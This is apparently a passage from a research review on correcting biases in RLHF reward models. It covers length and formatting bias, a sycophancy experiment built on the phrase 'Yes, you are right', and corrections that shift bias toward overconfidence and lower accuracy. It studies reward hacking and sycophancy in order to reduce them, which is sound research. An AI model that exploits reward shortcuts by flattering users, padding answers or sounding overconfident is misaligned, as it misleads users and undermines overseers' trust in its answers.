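On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, DIR reduced the Pearson correlation between reward and length from 0.533 for the ordinary model to 0.468. The reduction was modest, though the largest among the methods compared. The ordinary model's correlation is surprising because preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average than rejected ones. The length bias therefore need not come from preferred answers being longer in most training pairs.

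A language model trained with DIR averaged 66.2 per cent across nine benchmarks, up from 62.8 before training. Most of the gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6 to 55.9 per cent. The average across the other eight benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points. On another test, the model's answers averaged 679 tokens instead of 754.

The penalty's weight strongly affected which comparisons the reward model got right. The more elaborate style belongs to the worse answer in RM-Bench's hard comparisons and to the better answer in its easy ones.

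| Penalty weight λ | Hard (per cent) | Normal (per cent) | Easy (per cent) | Overall (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 69.4 |
| 10 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 70.2 |

The larger weight mainly moved errors from hard comparisons to easy ones, much as the marginal penalty did with smiling men and women in CelebA. It also clearly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, another test of reward models, so Li, Cheng and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments.

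The formatting experiment added pairs in which the two answers differed only in bold text or lists and the formatted one was always marked as better. These pairs made up about 2 per cent of the training data. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold answers 89.0 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent. DIR brought these rates to 51.2 and 52.0 per cent, close to the ideal of 50. With DIR, accuracy rose on three parts of RewardBench and fell on the fourth, from 98.3 to 93.0 per cent. Removing the added pairs reduced the bias just as well, but accuracy was lower on all four parts.

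### Matching rewards across lengths

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy instead of mutual information. The marginal version sorts answers into bins by length and penalises the difference between the reward distributions of every pair of bins. The conditional version does the same separately for preferred and rejected answers.

They justify the marginal version with a causal diagram in which the part of an answer that length does not affect is statistically independent of length. That assumption is doubtful when an answer is long partly for good reason. A writer who includes more relevant facts usually needs more words, so content and length are related before anyone rates the answer.

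For length, Wang, Zhao and colleagues report that both versions gave higher win rates at a given answer length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Larger penalty weights made the reward model rank shorter answers higher.

Their sycophancy experiment shows a clearer difference between the marginal and conditional penalties. They added the words "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80 per cent of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20, which gives H(Y|A) = 0.72 bits. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. These made up 92.7 per cent of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6 with the marginal penalty and 19.8 with the conditional one. However, in the published prompt template the user's guess is correct, so the phrase is true. The experiment therefore measures dependence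 on a phrase rather than willingness to endorse mistakes, and they do not report whether the answers remained correct.

Accuracy figures are available for another experiment, in which models classified reviews as positive or negative. The training data linked positive reviews to a particular topic, such as food. The table averages the results over three topics per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the topic, and bias is the average size of the topic's influence on the prediction, where zero is best.

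| Reviews | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, marginal | Accuracy, conditional | Bias, ordinary | Bias, marginal | Bias, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets, but its accuracy on IMDB fell to 57.6 per cent, not far above guessing, so its low bias there is not impressive. Neither version was reliably more accurate than the other.

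### Tests at different correlation strengths

No published study appears to have gradually strengthened the correlation between an attribute and human preference until a penalty on a reward model stopped working. The closest is a sycophancy experiment by Li, Cheng and colleagues, who varied how often the phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared in the preferred answer. They tested each reward model on unchanged answers and again with the phrase added to the worse answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent when 80 per cent of training pairs contained the phrase.

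| Phrase in preferred answer | Ordinary, unchanged | Ordinary, phrase added | DIR, unchanged | DIR, phrase added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of affected pairs | 82.3 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 92.2 |
| 50% | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| 70% | 86.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

At 70 per cent, adding the phrase lowered the ordinary model's score by 6.7 points and DIR's by only 1.0, so the penalty worked. At 50 per cent, the phrase carried no information about the preference, and a model that ignored it would have scored the same on both tests. DIR instead gained 4.1 points when the worse answer contained the phrase, which suggests that it had learned to score answers lower for containing it.

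The 30 and 70 per cent settings give equally strong correlations in opposite directions, so the experiment tests only a weak correlation and no correlation. H(Y|A) over the whole training set never falls below about 0.9 bits. The experiment therefore cannot show whether these methods have a breaking point like those on CelebA, where H(Y|A) was below 0.1 bits.

### When a length penalty shifts the bias elsewhere

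Removing one shortcut can also make a language model rely on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a direct length penalty, which subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. This is simpler than a mutual information penalty but targets the same attribute. The table compares training with no penalty and with the largest penalty.

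| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With a length penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models tend to score poorly. The words used to express doubt are therefore an example of legitimate length.

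Length may also be connected to sycophancy. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested an existing method that adjusts rewards for length after training. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before. The accuracies in *ODIN* imply the same gap between pooled and paired comparisons.

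They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes real quality, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because training changes which answers the language model writes. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

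Other work from 2026 mostly uses different remedies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features and reports rewards that vary less with length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the training pairs and finds that even weights based only on length improve accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), however, the rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after correction in one comparison and did not change significantly in three others.

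Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward on at least two different language models, either by training them against it or by using it to select their best answers, and then measuring correctness alongside length, confidence and sycophancy. Correctness is the most useful of these measures when the penalised attribute is partly a legitimate sign of quality, because it can show whether shorter answers have lost padding or substance.
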